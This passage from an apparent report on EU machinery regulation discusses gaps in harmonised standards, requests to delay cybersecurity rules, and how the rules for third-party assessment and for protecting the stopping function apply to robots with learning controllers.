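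They also object that the rules will apply before the standards are ready. In April 2026, the Commission was reviewing about 670 existing standards for use under the new regulation. *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), from the construction equipment association CECE, reports that the Commission will recognise standards with gaps, but with restrictions. A robot maker could then rely on a standard for its guards and brakes but not for its learned person detector. Until suitable standards exist, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to take the latest science and technology into account. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a manufacturer can prove safety in another way, but it must then make the argument itself.

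Some manufacturers wanted to delay the rules on protecting machines from tampering and cyberattacks, which include the duty to log software versions. The Commission received many requests for a postponement in position papers and replied in April that it foresaw no delay.

People concerned with safety at work worry mainly about what replaces the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says the Omnibus reorganises manufacturers' obligations without removing them, but that its effectiveness depends on requirements the Commission has yet to write. If the Commission adds them at the last moment, robots sold in the first 18 months under the Machinery Regulation will not have to meet them. The regulation's own limits on learning apply from the first day, and AI in other regulated products also has until August 2028. These points only partly answer the concern, because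 a specific rule on feedback loops would have applied a year earlier under the original timetable.

A safety advocate could also object that the requirement for outside assessment depends on whether the learning system performs a safety function, not on how dangerous the learning is. A network that learns to drive a heavy robot faster needs no assessment by a notified body as long as a separate system is responsible for stopping the robot. The regulation addresses this by protecting the stopping function from change, much as a safety filter protects people from a controller that is still learning. This works only if the manufacturer has identified every hazard the stopping function must cover, including hazards the robot has not yet learned to create.
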